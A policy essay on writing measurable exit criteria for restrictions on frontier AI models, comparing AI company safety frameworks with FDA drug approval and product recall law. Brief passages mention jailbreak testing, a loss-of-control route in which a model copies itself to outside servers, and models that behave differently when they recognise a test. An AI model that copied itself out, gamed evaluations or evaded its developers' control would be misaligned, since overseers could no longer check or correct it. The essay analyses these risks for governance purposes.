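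The **harm route** is the sequence of steps by which the model would contribute to harm, together with the person who would take them. xAI's previous framework (2025) gives a usable example. xAI worked with outside specialists to list the stages at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would need help, including planning, evading supply controls, obtaining materials and carrying out laboratory methods. Its filters were meant to block assistance at those stages. Testers can use a list like this to decide what to ask the model for.

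The route should also specify the attacker. Anthropic distinguishes people with an undergraduate science education from a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Filters that stop the first group might barely slow the second, so a criterion that mentions only "malicious actors" leaves unclear which attackers the safeguards must stop.

Other dangers are harder to divide into steps. In 2025 xAI was still looking for comparable stages in cyberattacks, and it calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". A drafter can pick one route to loss of control, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and state that the test covers no other. The restriction could then end only for that route.

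Biological misuse has at least three candidate observables. Testers can count how many forbidden questions the model answers. This is easy to do but only distantly related to the harm, since a weapon requires much more than one answer. Testers can also measure how many skilled attackers obtain everything on the list, or run a laboratory trial to see whether novices with the model do better than novices without it.

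The trial comes closest to measuring the harm, but Anthropic (2026), explaining the February rewrite of its policy, reports that an extensive laboratory trial it supported produced ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The attacker count is probably the best compromise for an exit criterion, because it measures protections directly and testers can repeat it for each new model.

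**The number** should follow from the tolerance and the harm route, as in the invented case, where protections had to stop 95% of groups. The drafter must also define the unit. Anthropic's threshold for automated research once referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean a doubling of progress in AI abilities or of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in April, when it settled on the first meaning.

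By July, another ambiguity had surfaced over whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down. Anthropic decided that it would not, and added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The factor of two had been there from the start, but Anthropic had to keep revising its account of what doubles and compared with what.

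Testers should remove a model's safeguards and give it good tools when they measure its dangerous abilities. Meta typically assesses its models before applying safeguards, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. To check whether the safeguards work, testers instead need to test the product exactly as customers will get it. The type of account also matters, because xAI's earlier framework allowed some vetted users to receive answers withheld from everyone else.

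A criterion based on how often a model answers harmful requests has to specify the test settings and the grader, since each could change the result. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI gave the model thousands of harmful requests in several languages and measured how often it answered in three settings: the plain request, a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safeguards) in the user's message, and a jailbreak in the system message, where a business customer places its instructions. Another AI model graded the responses.

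After these four steps, the original phrase might read:

> The company may release the model to the public when fewer than 1 in 20 trained testers get correct and complete answers to every question in Annex A. Each tester works for 40 hours through an ordinary customer account and may use any jailbreak.

This condition still lacks a required number of testers and a margin for chance. The 40 hours may also be too short, because a real group could spend months. But a critic can now object to a particular figure and propose another, which nobody can do with the word "sufficiently".

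### Two numbers that prove little

xAI's framework of December 2025 contained two numerical conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, and it had to give dishonest responses less than half the time on a public test called MASK. In form, these were more checkable than anything in the table above. They also show how little a checkable number can establish.

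The first figure matches the 1 in 20 in the draft clause, but it is measured per query rather than per attacker, and an attacker can reword a question and ask again. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts and about a 90% chance in 45.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and clustered failures may be worse. Suppose 49 questions in a set of 1,000 are about one laboratory method, and the model answers all 49 and refuses the rest. Its answer rate is 4.9%, so it passes, even though its answers teach the whole method. A drafter could prevent this by applying the limit separately to each step of the harm route.

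xAI also left out the test conditions. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A model might answer 1% of plain requests and 15% of jailbroken ones, and would then pass or fail depending on the reading. Since the questions were internal, outsiders could not run the test themselves.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the limit. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives refusal rates for five models on two sets of dangerous requests. If every request that a model did not refuse counts as answered, xAI's limit would produce these verdicts:

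| Model | Biological requests refused | Verdict | Chemical requests refused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 95.4% | Pass | 99.8% | Pass |
| Muse Spark | 98.0% | Pass | 99.4% | Pass |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | Fail | 88.4% | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | Pass | 97.6% | Pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | Fail | 96.6% | Pass |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fails badly on one question set and passes on the other. Meta ran these tests, including those on its rivals' models, and a low refusal rate may partly reflect harmless questions in the set. Even so, "1 in 20" has no fixed meaning until the criterion identifies the questions.

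The MASK condition has a different weakness, which is that it measures something far from the risk it is used to judge. xAI used it as its threshold for loss of control, but the test, as xAI describes it, compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which presents the test, describes more than 1,000 public examples and calls the work "only a first step".

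Honesty is worth measuring, but a pass here gives almost no information about whether people could shut the model down. A model that lies under pressure from a user is arguably being too obedient. One that would resist its developers' control might score very well, particularly if it recognised the test, and xAI's own framework warns that models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. The limit was also generous, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still qualify.

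xAI did not apply even this limit strictly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's remark that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, posed no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule contained no exception for coding models. At least the number made the departure visible, and a critic could quote the rule beside the excuse.

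The June 2026 framework no longer includes either number. xAI still reports honesty results, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a variant called MASK-Rectified, and the company corrected its MASK results five days after first publishing the card. If the old limit had still applied, somebody would have had to decide whether the new variant counted and what to do if a correction moved a released model across the limit. A criterion that relies on a benchmark should therefore specify the version and how to handle corrected results.

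### The case for vague wording

Vague wording has a respectable defence in legal theory. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. Rules take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to follow and enforce, since drivers and judges have to work out what is allowed each time. Rules are therefore better when similar cases recur often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

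On that reasoning, AI releases look like candidates for standards, because a few companies release a modest number of frontier models, each somewhat different from the last. A test that a regulator spent a year perfecting for chatbots might not suit a new model that mostly operates other software.

Developers add that fixed tests can miss unforeseen dangers. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that they might overlook emerging risks or be stricter than the danger required. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power, because the science was too immature to justify a precise figure. In its current policy, Anthropic describes fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

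Anthropic's experience with capability thresholds is the best evidence on this side. In its February explanation, it wrote that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The same month, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required more subjective judgement than it would like.

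### Why a number is still worth having

Most of that evidence concerns triggers. It is hard to establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a company that can't tell may reasonably assume it could, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. That assumption settles the trigger, so the remaining question is whether the protections hold. Testers can attack protections directly and count the results. They may miss a method that a criminal later finds, but this leaves less uncertainty than there is about what a model might enable.

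In his comparison, Kaplow also assumes that someone, usually a court with no stake in the answer, decides what a standard requires after the event. Under the company policies, the developer writes the standard, interprets it and profits from a favourable reading. Judging afterwards also works poorly where the first mistake could kill many people. Both are reasons to settle more of the standard's content beforehand, even if drafting takes more work.

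Precision also makes lapses easier to detect. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, a delay nobody could have identified if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". It also reported that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

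Anthropic instead concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility. It extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had led to rushed testing. It may well have been right about the interval, since three days made no difference to safety. The buffer is a stronger case for keeping numbers, because it was meant to guarantee a margin and Anthropic's methods could not confirm that the margin existed. Outsiders would not have seen this problem under a vaguer policy.

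Unforeseen risks are a good reason not to lift a restriction just because a numerical threshold is met, but they don't justify omitting the threshold. A criterion can require the threshold to be met and still let the decision-maker extend the restriction for a danger the test didn't cover, with written reasons and for a limited period, say 90 days. A fixed rule then covers the foreseeable risks, and only the rest are left to a standard that requires judgment. This arrangement errs towards keeping restrictions that should be lifted, so it needs the time limit to stop opponents of release from always raising one more danger.

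### When companies must answer for their own text

Until recently, a developer that broke its safety policy risked little beyond embarrassment. Two laws have begun to change this. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company may have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

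SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. As xAI quotes it, a catastrophic risk is a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. For likelihood, the definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The company therefore has to decide what probability of such harm is acceptable, which is the figure an exit criterion most needs.

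Holding companies to their own text also gives them a reason to commit to less in it. If a model had answered 6% of restricted queries, a regulator with access to the test could have shown a breach of xAI's 2025 limit. Under the 2026 text, the regulator would probably have to show that xAI went ahead without determining that the risks were acceptable, or that the determination was a sham. xAI gives no reason for removing the numbers. It may have removed them because they were poor measures, but lawyers trying to limit the company's legal exposure would have recommended the same edit.

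Enforcement may also not cover a company's best-known safety document. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. It uses its better-known Preparedness Framework for practices that in some cases go beyond the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and separate compliance documents address the statutory definition. Anyone relying on a company's promise should therefore check that it appears in a document the company is legally answerable for.

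The EU Code has made the documents more similar in structure. METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with headings for risk analysis, risk acceptance and the effectiveness of mitigations, and placeholders for each company's own content. OpenAI and xAI now use many of the same headings. A shared outline makes it easier to see what is missing, such as tiers in xAI's document, but a company can fill in every section without committing to a single figure.

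A legislature could close much of this gap without choosing the figures itself. It could require every capability threshold in a framework to come with a control threshold, a test method and the reasoning that connects them to a stated tolerance. Omitting any of these would be a violation. The legislature would also have to define "measurable", which the US Endangered Species Act does not do for its recovery criteria.

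## Setting the burden of proof: how drug regulation does it

A measurable threshold leaves open who must produce the measurement and what happens if nobody does. Drug law settles both questions by forbidding the sale of every new drug until the sponsor, the company that wants to sell it, supplies a specified kind of evidence. The ban is precautionary because it applies before anyone has shown the drug to be harmful, and the approval standard is its exit criterion. Regulators have applied this criterion to thousands of drugs, so we can learn from its failures as well as its wording.

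### A standing ban with a written exit

Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code bans unapproved new drugs and lists the grounds for refusing an application. The government must refuse if tests show that the drug is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe", or if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. It must also refuse if it lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works. If none of the listed grounds applies, it "shall" approve the drug. Missing evidence therefore counts against the applicant, but the government can't keep the ban in place because of general unease.

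Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962. According to a Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw, the amended law also directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to withdraw earlier approvals that lacked evidence of effectiveness. So companies had to meet the new requirement even for drugs they were already selling.

The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. That definition alone is hardly easier to check than "adequate safeguards". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* requires a study to have a stated objective, a description of how the sponsor will analyse the results, and a comparison that allows a numerical estimate of the drug's effect. The sponsor must choose patients who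 have the disease and assign them to groups in a way that minimises bias, ordinarily at random. It must also limit bias among patients and observers, for instance by not telling them who received the drug. Studies without a control group can support an approval but can't be its only basis.

The regulation specifies what kind of evidence counts but sets no threshold for approval. It leaves FDA to judge how much benefit justifies which side effects, which is why Forrest and colleagues could complain that the agency has no explicit decision criteria. The head of FDA's drug centre may also waive any of the listed characteristics for a particular study. A sponsor that petitions for a waiver must name the requirement, explain why it doesn't reasonably apply and describe any alternative procedure.

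FDA may deny a company a hearing if its evidence plainly fails the standard, and a precise standard also makes such failures easier to establish. *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, reproduced on OpenJurist, concerns the limits of this power. The Supreme Court had earlier accepted such denials, but not where a regulation is so imprecise that nobody can say confidently from the papers that the company has failed. FDA can see from the papers that a control group is missing, but it may need witnesses to settle whether a test was "adequate". An AI regulator with a precise criterion could likewise reject weak applications quickly.

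### How many trials are enough

The FDA generally read the plural "investigations" as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results for a closely related disease or for similar drugs. Practice then changed substantially under the same standard. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

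In February 2026, two senior FDA officials declared one pivotal trial the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) concede that a second trial protects strongly against luck. If a drug does nothing, one trial will favour it by chance 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both favour it about 6 times. But they argue that companies now understand the biology of their drugs much better, so fewer of the drugs they test do nothing.

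How much a second trial matters depends on the share of candidate drugs that work. Suppose 1,000 drugs go to trial and each trial detects 90% of those that work. If 500 work, a one-trial rule approves 450 of them and about 12 useless drugs, so under 3% of approvals are mistakes. If only 100 work, it approves 90 of them and about 22 useless drugs, so a fifth of approvals are mistakes. In the second case, a two-trial rule would approve fewer than one useless drug, but it would also reject 19 of the 100 working drugs instead of 10. One trial can therefore be enough, as Prasad and Makary argue, if they are right about the share of candidates that work.

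In June, FDA put a version of the policy into draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft drops an earlier discussion of when a single trial might be equivalent to two, and requires a sponsor with one trial always to add confirmatory evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft adjusts the statistical threshold to the drug's prospects. The usual cut-off, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of success, may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work, and FDA may accept a weaker result where the other evidence is strong. The firm also thinks the draft could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

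The draft doesn't bind FDA or anyone else. Comments closed on 22 September, and *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a 3 December column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, still describes a change in default practice under an unchanged law. The column also objects that relying on one trial makes a sponsor more vulnerable to supply failures. If each trial has a 4% chance of being ruined by such a failure, a sponsor with one trial has a 4% chance of ending up with no sound data, compared with 0.16% for a sponsor with two independent trials. Leaders of the European Medicines Agency have argued against making one trial a rigid default.

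The way the officials announced the policy also caused trouble. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and published it. Makary and Prasad had used journal articles for other policies as well. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* that the acting commissioner disowned two of those articles in July, after both men had left their posts. The one-trial article was not among them. According to a critical statement in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), researchers did not know what was official policy. A sponsor can't plan a trial costing tens of millions of dollars around a criterion if it can't tell which document sets the official policy.

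### The clinical hold

Companies have to test drugs on people before they can apply for approval, so the law exempts trials from the ban. A sponsor may begin a trial 30 days after sending FDA its plans and safety data, unless FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) sets out the procedure.

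1. FDA finds one of the listed grounds. For a phase 1 trial, the earliest kind in humans, these include an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. In later phases, FDA may also act on a plan that is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives.
2. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor.
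3. FDA issues the order, by telephone if necessary, naming the trials and briefly giving the reason. The sponsor may not give the drug to new patients, and those already taking it should normally stop.
4. Within 30 days, the director of the responsible FDA division sends a written explanation.
5. The sponsor asks in writing for FDA to lift the hold, and submits a "complete response" to the issues in the order.
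6. Within 30 calendar days of receiving both, FDA lifts or maintains the hold and gives its reasons in writing.

The sponsor may ask FDA to reconsider. If a hold on all of a drug's trials lasts a year or more, FDA may reclassify the application as inactive.

The order names a deficiency, which usually implies the remedy. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a trial that would dose every volunteer at the same time with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. The sponsor can respond by staggering the doses. The sponsor does not have to guess what would satisfy the regulator, even if no general rule anticipated the problem.

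If FDA is silent for 30 days after the first submission, the trial may start, but if it is silent after a complete response to a hold, the hold continues. These opposite defaults are defensible because FDA has identified a problem only in the second case. Congress imposed the 30-day limit for answering a complete response, as FDA acknowledged when it amended its rule in 1998, but missing the deadline does not lift the hold.

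The procedure has two weaknesses. FDA may lift a hold when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies "or otherwise satisfies the agency", which leaves the criterion to the agency's discretion at the last step. The 30-day period also begins only with a complete response, so a dispute over completeness can keep it from starting. A drafter adapting the procedure for AI could give the regulator ten days to list anything missing, after which the response would count as complete if the regulator had listed nothing.

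Even so, the hold is much better drafted than another exit in the same area of law. The U.S. Code requires the government to reinstate a drug's withdrawn approval "whenever" it finds that "the facts so require". That provision has no measure, evidence requirement or deadline.

### Two margins for diabetes drugs

FDA's most useful numerical criterion came out of a scare over GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), which FDA had approved because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 a meta-analysis of earlier trials estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the true effect might have been trivial or close to a doubling. FDA responded in 2008 with guidance recommending that makers of diabetes drugs run trials to measure cardiovascular risk (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

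These trials typically counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and compared patients on the new drug with a control group. A risk ratio of 1 means that these events were equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 1.3 means that they were 30% more common with the drug. Since any trial yields only an estimate, FDA looked at the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the highest ratio still compatible with the data. FDA later told its advisers that sponsors had to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval and a ratio of 1.3 after it. A sponsor that had ruled out 1.3 before approval generally did not need the second trial.

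If 20 in every 1,000 control patients have an event each year, a ratio of 1.8 would mean 36 events among 1,000 patients on the drug, and 1.3 would mean 26. Meeting the first margin would therefore rule out 16 or more extra events a year per 1,000 patients, and meeting the second would rule out six or more.

How a trial fared depended on the observed ratio and on how many events it recorded. These are approximate results for trials with two groups of equal size:

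| Events in the trial | Observed ratio | Upper end of the interval | Below 1.8? | Below 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.40 | No | No |
| 122 | 1.0 | 1.43 | Yes | No |
| 122 | 1.3 | 1.85 | No | No |
| 611 | 1.0 | 1.17 | Yes | Yes |
| 611 | 1.1 | 1.29 | Yes | Yes |
| 611 | 1.2 | 1.41 | Yes | No |

The trial in the first row found no difference between the groups but still failed, because 20 events were too few to rule out a doubling of the risk. Under this rule, a sponsor gained nothing by running a small study and reporting that it had seen no harm, which is why the rule is worth copying.

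The fifth row shows that a drug could meet the stricter margin even if patients taking it had 10% more events in the trial, so a pass did not mean that the drug was harmless. With 611 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 10% would have had a slightly better than even chance of passing. FDA had decided to tolerate a specific, nonzero amount of uncertainty about harm.

A harmless drug has a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 margin if the trial records 122 events, and the same chance of meeting the 1.3 margin with 611, five times as many. At 20 events per 1,000 patients a year, a sponsor would need about 10,000 patients for three years to record 611. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial (the kind that decides an approval), and a trial of this size would probably cost at least $150 million. With two margins, a useful drug could reach patients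 before the larger trial ended, but those patients took a drug whose risk FDA had bounded only loosely.

Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018) counted eight drugs with completed outcome trials by October 2018. None of the trials found the kind of increased cardiovascular risk that prompted the guidance, and a few found benefits. In the empagliflozin trial, published in 2015, patients on the drug had 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths than those on placebo.

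The trial of another drug, saxagliptin, showed that the measure could miss a harm. The drug's ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was almost exactly 1, well inside both margins. But patients taking it were hospitalized for heart failure 27% more often, and the main count did not include heart failure. The investigators detected the problem because they had recorded more than the criterion required.

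In March 2020, FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement (FDA, 2020). PharmaNewsIntelligence's *FDA Proposes Broad Approach to Clinical Trials for Diabetes Drugs* quotes FDA's explanation that sponsors had shown the drugs to carry no excess risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by a blocked blood supply. AJMC's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on T2D Medication Safety Trials* reports that FDA dropped its request that every sponsor rule out a specific degree of that risk, and that its advisers had wanted safety data on more than the heart. The new draft replaced the margins with longer exposure and a broader range of safety checks.

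The 2008 guidance was probably reasonable, since nobody knew the answer until the trials ran. Its flaw was that it set a precise exit for each drug but none for the requirement itself. Alarm about one drug had led FDA to impose the requirement on all its successors, and it lasted more than 11 years. FDA could have committed at the start to dropping the requirement for any class of drugs once three drugs in that class had met the 1.3 margin. FDA would then have had to act on the evidence for ending the requirement as it arrived.

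### Rosiglitazone and clozapine

Rosiglitazone stayed on the US market, but in September 2010 FDA restricted it to patients already taking it successfully and to those whose blood sugar other drugs could not control. The agency also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD, a trial of about 4,400 patients that had found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. Critics distrusted RECORD because doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, which could have influenced how they reported events.

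So the FDA had named the evidence it wanted but not the result that would end the restriction. It also halted TIDE, a trial that would have compared rosiglitazone directly with its main rival, pioglitazone. There was an ethical case for halting the trial, since volunteers would have been taking a drug suspected of causing harm, but doing so removed the study most likely to settle the question. Anyone restricting an AI system should check whether the restriction also forbids the tests that could end it, for example by denying outside researchers access to the model.

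Researchers at Duke University re-examined the RECORD data and largely confirmed the original findings. They estimated a ratio of 0.95 for cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined, with an upper bound of about 1.17. The FDA eased the restrictions in November 2013 and removed the remaining special programme two years later.

Rosiglitazone would have met the 1.3 margin on the combined measure, so by that measure the restriction was wrongly kept in place, as the case is usually described. On heart attacks alone, which had caused the alarm, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 1.6, so the drug would have failed the same test. The drug also kept its prominent warning about heart failure. FDA did not specify in the 2010 restriction which measure mattered, so it had to choose after everyone had seen the results.

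Clozapine is a different case because nobody disputed the danger. It treats schizophrenia that other drugs have not relieved, but in a small share of patients it causes a severe loss of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. From its US approval in 1989, pharmacies could supply it only to patients with recent blood tests. Under the final version of this system, prescribers and pharmacies had to enrol in a national programme, and prescribers had to submit the test results.

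In November 2024 FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's reporting requirements were not necessary for safe use. In February 2025 FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part, and that June it formally ended the programme, though it still recommends the blood tests. The programme had made a drug with few substitutes harder to obtain, since a missing form could interrupt treatment, and by then doctors knew how to watch for the danger without it.

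This is also wrongful retention, but an unusual case of it, because the danger was still real and the programme contributed less to controlling it than before. An exit criterion that required clozapine to be harmless could never have been met. A better criterion would have been whether compulsory reporting made patients any safer than the same blood tests without reporting. An equivalent case in AI would be a compulsory pre-release review that catches nothing the developer's own tests have missed.

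### Surrogates and late trials

Regulators set both diabetes margins because blood sugar is an imperfect surrogate for patients' health. It is easy to measure, and lowering it generally helps patients, but a drug could lower it and still damage the heart in some other way. Cardiologists had found a similar problem with a different surrogate in 1989. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, and doctors assumed that this would prevent deaths. But patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate than those taking placebo.

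FDA nevertheless relies on surrogates, because waiting for deaths or disability can take years. Under accelerated approval, it may approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and it normally requires the sponsor to confirm the benefit afterwards. Drugs approved this way sometimes prove to have large benefits. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths then fell by enough to show up in national statistics.

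In February 2011, FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, because it had reduced births before 37 weeks in one trial. That reduction was used as a proxy for healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found neither fewer early births nor healthier babies. FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. This wrongful release lasted 12 years, including four after the confirmatory trial's decisive result.

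Confirmatory trials are delayed because a company that can already sell a drug has little to gain from the trial and could lose the market, and patients have less reason to join a trial of something their doctor can prescribe. Congress responded in 2022 by letting FDA require the trial to be under way before approval and by speeding up withdrawal. But approval still does not lapse automatically when a trial fails or runs late. A provisional release of an AI system could end automatically on a fixed date unless the developer had produced the confirming result by then.

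FDA's June 2026 draft favours measures of how patients feel, function or survive where those are feasible, but it also makes a single trial the normal route. Arnold & Porter reads the preference for direct measures as a sign that FDA may be becoming less supportive of accelerated approval. A single trial of a surrogate combines the weakness of relying on one trial with the weakness of measuring patient benefit indirectly. Prasad and Makary recognise this, and say that FDA may still ask for more than one trial where the outcome is a surrogate.

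### What carries over to AI

The burden of proof is the part of drug regulation that applies best to AI restrictions. A restriction can end only when the upper confidence bound on the safeguards' failure rate falls below a stated limit, just as a diabetes drug had to rule out a stated risk ratio. A developer that ran 20 attacks and saw no failures would not pass a 10% limit, because a safeguard that fails one time in ten will still stop all 20 attacks about 12% of the time. Too little testing would count against the applicant, as in the first row of the table.

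The hold procedure needs even less adaptation. A regulator doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to list the deficiencies that led it to stop a release, or to commit to answering the developer's response by a set date. It could do much the same for products with known faults, where recall law has its own methods.

Staged margins are riskier to adopt for AI. Letting a developer serve a few thousand customers under a looser limit, and everyone under a stricter one, makes sense only if the harms in the first stage are tolerable and the company can withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't withdraw it because nobody can recall every copy.

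A more basic difference is that a drug stays the same. The regulation on adequate studies requires the test drug to be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise the results would not apply to what patients later take. An AI company may change the model, its instructions, its filters and the tools it can use several times a month, so a test result may describe a product that no longer exists. The criterion therefore has to identify the version that passed and list the changes that void the result and require a new test. The list should include new weights and weaker filters, but not cosmetic changes such as a new colour scheme. Without such a list, the developer could argue that the approval covers every update, and a critic could argue that it covers none.

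Randomised trials are only partly applicable to AI systems. Researchers can randomly assign novices to use a model, or attackers to face its filters, but they cannot measure the outcome that matters most. The diabetes trials worked because heart attacks and strokes are common enough to count. Biological attacks carried out with an AI system's help are so rare that any feasible trial would record none in either group, which would make the ratio between the groups meaningless.

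AI exit criteria will depend on surrogate measures even more than drug approvals do, and usually no later trial will reveal that a surrogate was misleading. Lifting a restriction would in effect be an accelerated approval without a confirmatory study. That is a reason to demand a wider safety margin, to use several surrogates that would fail in different ways, and to keep the power to reimpose the restriction.

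Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for, yet the main count in the diabetes trials still left out heart failure. AI testers have a much shorter record to learn from. Unlike drug testers, they also face opponents, because criminals will search for ways around a filter. A failure rate measured in March may therefore be too low by June, even if the product has not changed.

A government can't use FDA's figures of 1.3 and 1.8 to decide how much risk people should bear from AI-assisted attacks. FDA could tolerate some uncertainty about heart attacks because the people who bore the risk also stood to benefit, and their doctors could warn them. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people who had never used the model.

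## Ending a restriction when a fault is fixed: product recall law

The FDA approves a drug when trials have shown its risks to be tolerable. Recall law covers products already on sale that turn out to be faulty, and the manufacturer's obligations usually end once it has removed or corrected the product. If the repair removes the danger, nobody has to estimate how much remains, which makes this exit criterion much easier to apply than the one for drugs.

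The simplest form of this exit applies to one object at a time. A US dealer may not deliver a new car under recall until the defect is fixed. The workshop's record shows whether the restriction has ended, and a dealer and a buyer would read it the same way. Ending the recall of a whole product line is harder because the manufacturer no longer holds most of the products.

### What FDA requires before it ends a recall

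Section 7.55 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, sets two conditions for ending a recall. The company must have made "all reasonable efforts" to remove or correct the product in line with its recall strategy, which is its plan for that recall. It must also be "reasonable to assume" that the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that suits the hazard. FDA then notifies the company in writing that the recall has ended. The company can also request termination by submitting its latest status report and an account of what happened to the product.

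| Part of the rule | Would opponents agree on whether the company met it? |
|---|---|
| Following the recall strategy | Yes, if the strategy is specific enough to compare with the company's records |
| "All reasonable efforts" | No. The rule sets no number of letters, calls or visits |
| "Reasonable to assume" that the product has gone | No. The rule sets no share that the company must recover |
| Correction or disposal that suits the hazard | Partly. FDA sorts recalls into three classes by hazard, but no class has a recovery figure |
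| Written notice from FDA | Yes |

Suppose a company has sent three rounds of letters and recovered 40% of a batch. The rule supports both the company's argument that it has done everything reasonable and the argument from a patients' group that most of the batch is still missing.

Counting effort makes sense for product recalls because customers will have used up or thrown away some of the product, and the company can't force the rest to reply, so a recall that required full recovery might never end. This reasoning seldom applies to an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers, since it can replace every copy itself. An AI criterion that copied "all reasonable efforts" would give that developer an unnecessary excuse for leaving some copies in place.

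The evidence FDA collects is more precise than its rule for ending a recall. CustomsMobile reproduces the regulation on status reports, which requires a company to report how many consignees (businesses that received the product) it notified, how many replied, and how many products each returned or corrected. A drafter could set thresholds for these counts. However, the reports stop when FDA terminates the recall, so no one can use them to tell whether FDA ended it too early.

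FDA has a tighter rule for infant formula. Under FindLaw's *Termination of an infant formula recall*, the agency will end the recall unless audits or other sources show that it has not been effective. The rule gives two grounds for that conclusion: distributors have failed to retrieve the formula, or stocks remain in distribution channels outside the company's direct control. An inspector can check both by visiting warehouses. The default is also clearer, because FDA needs evidence to refuse termination. That default would be risky if FDA could not find leftover stock, so the rule depends on the audits.

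### Effectiveness checks

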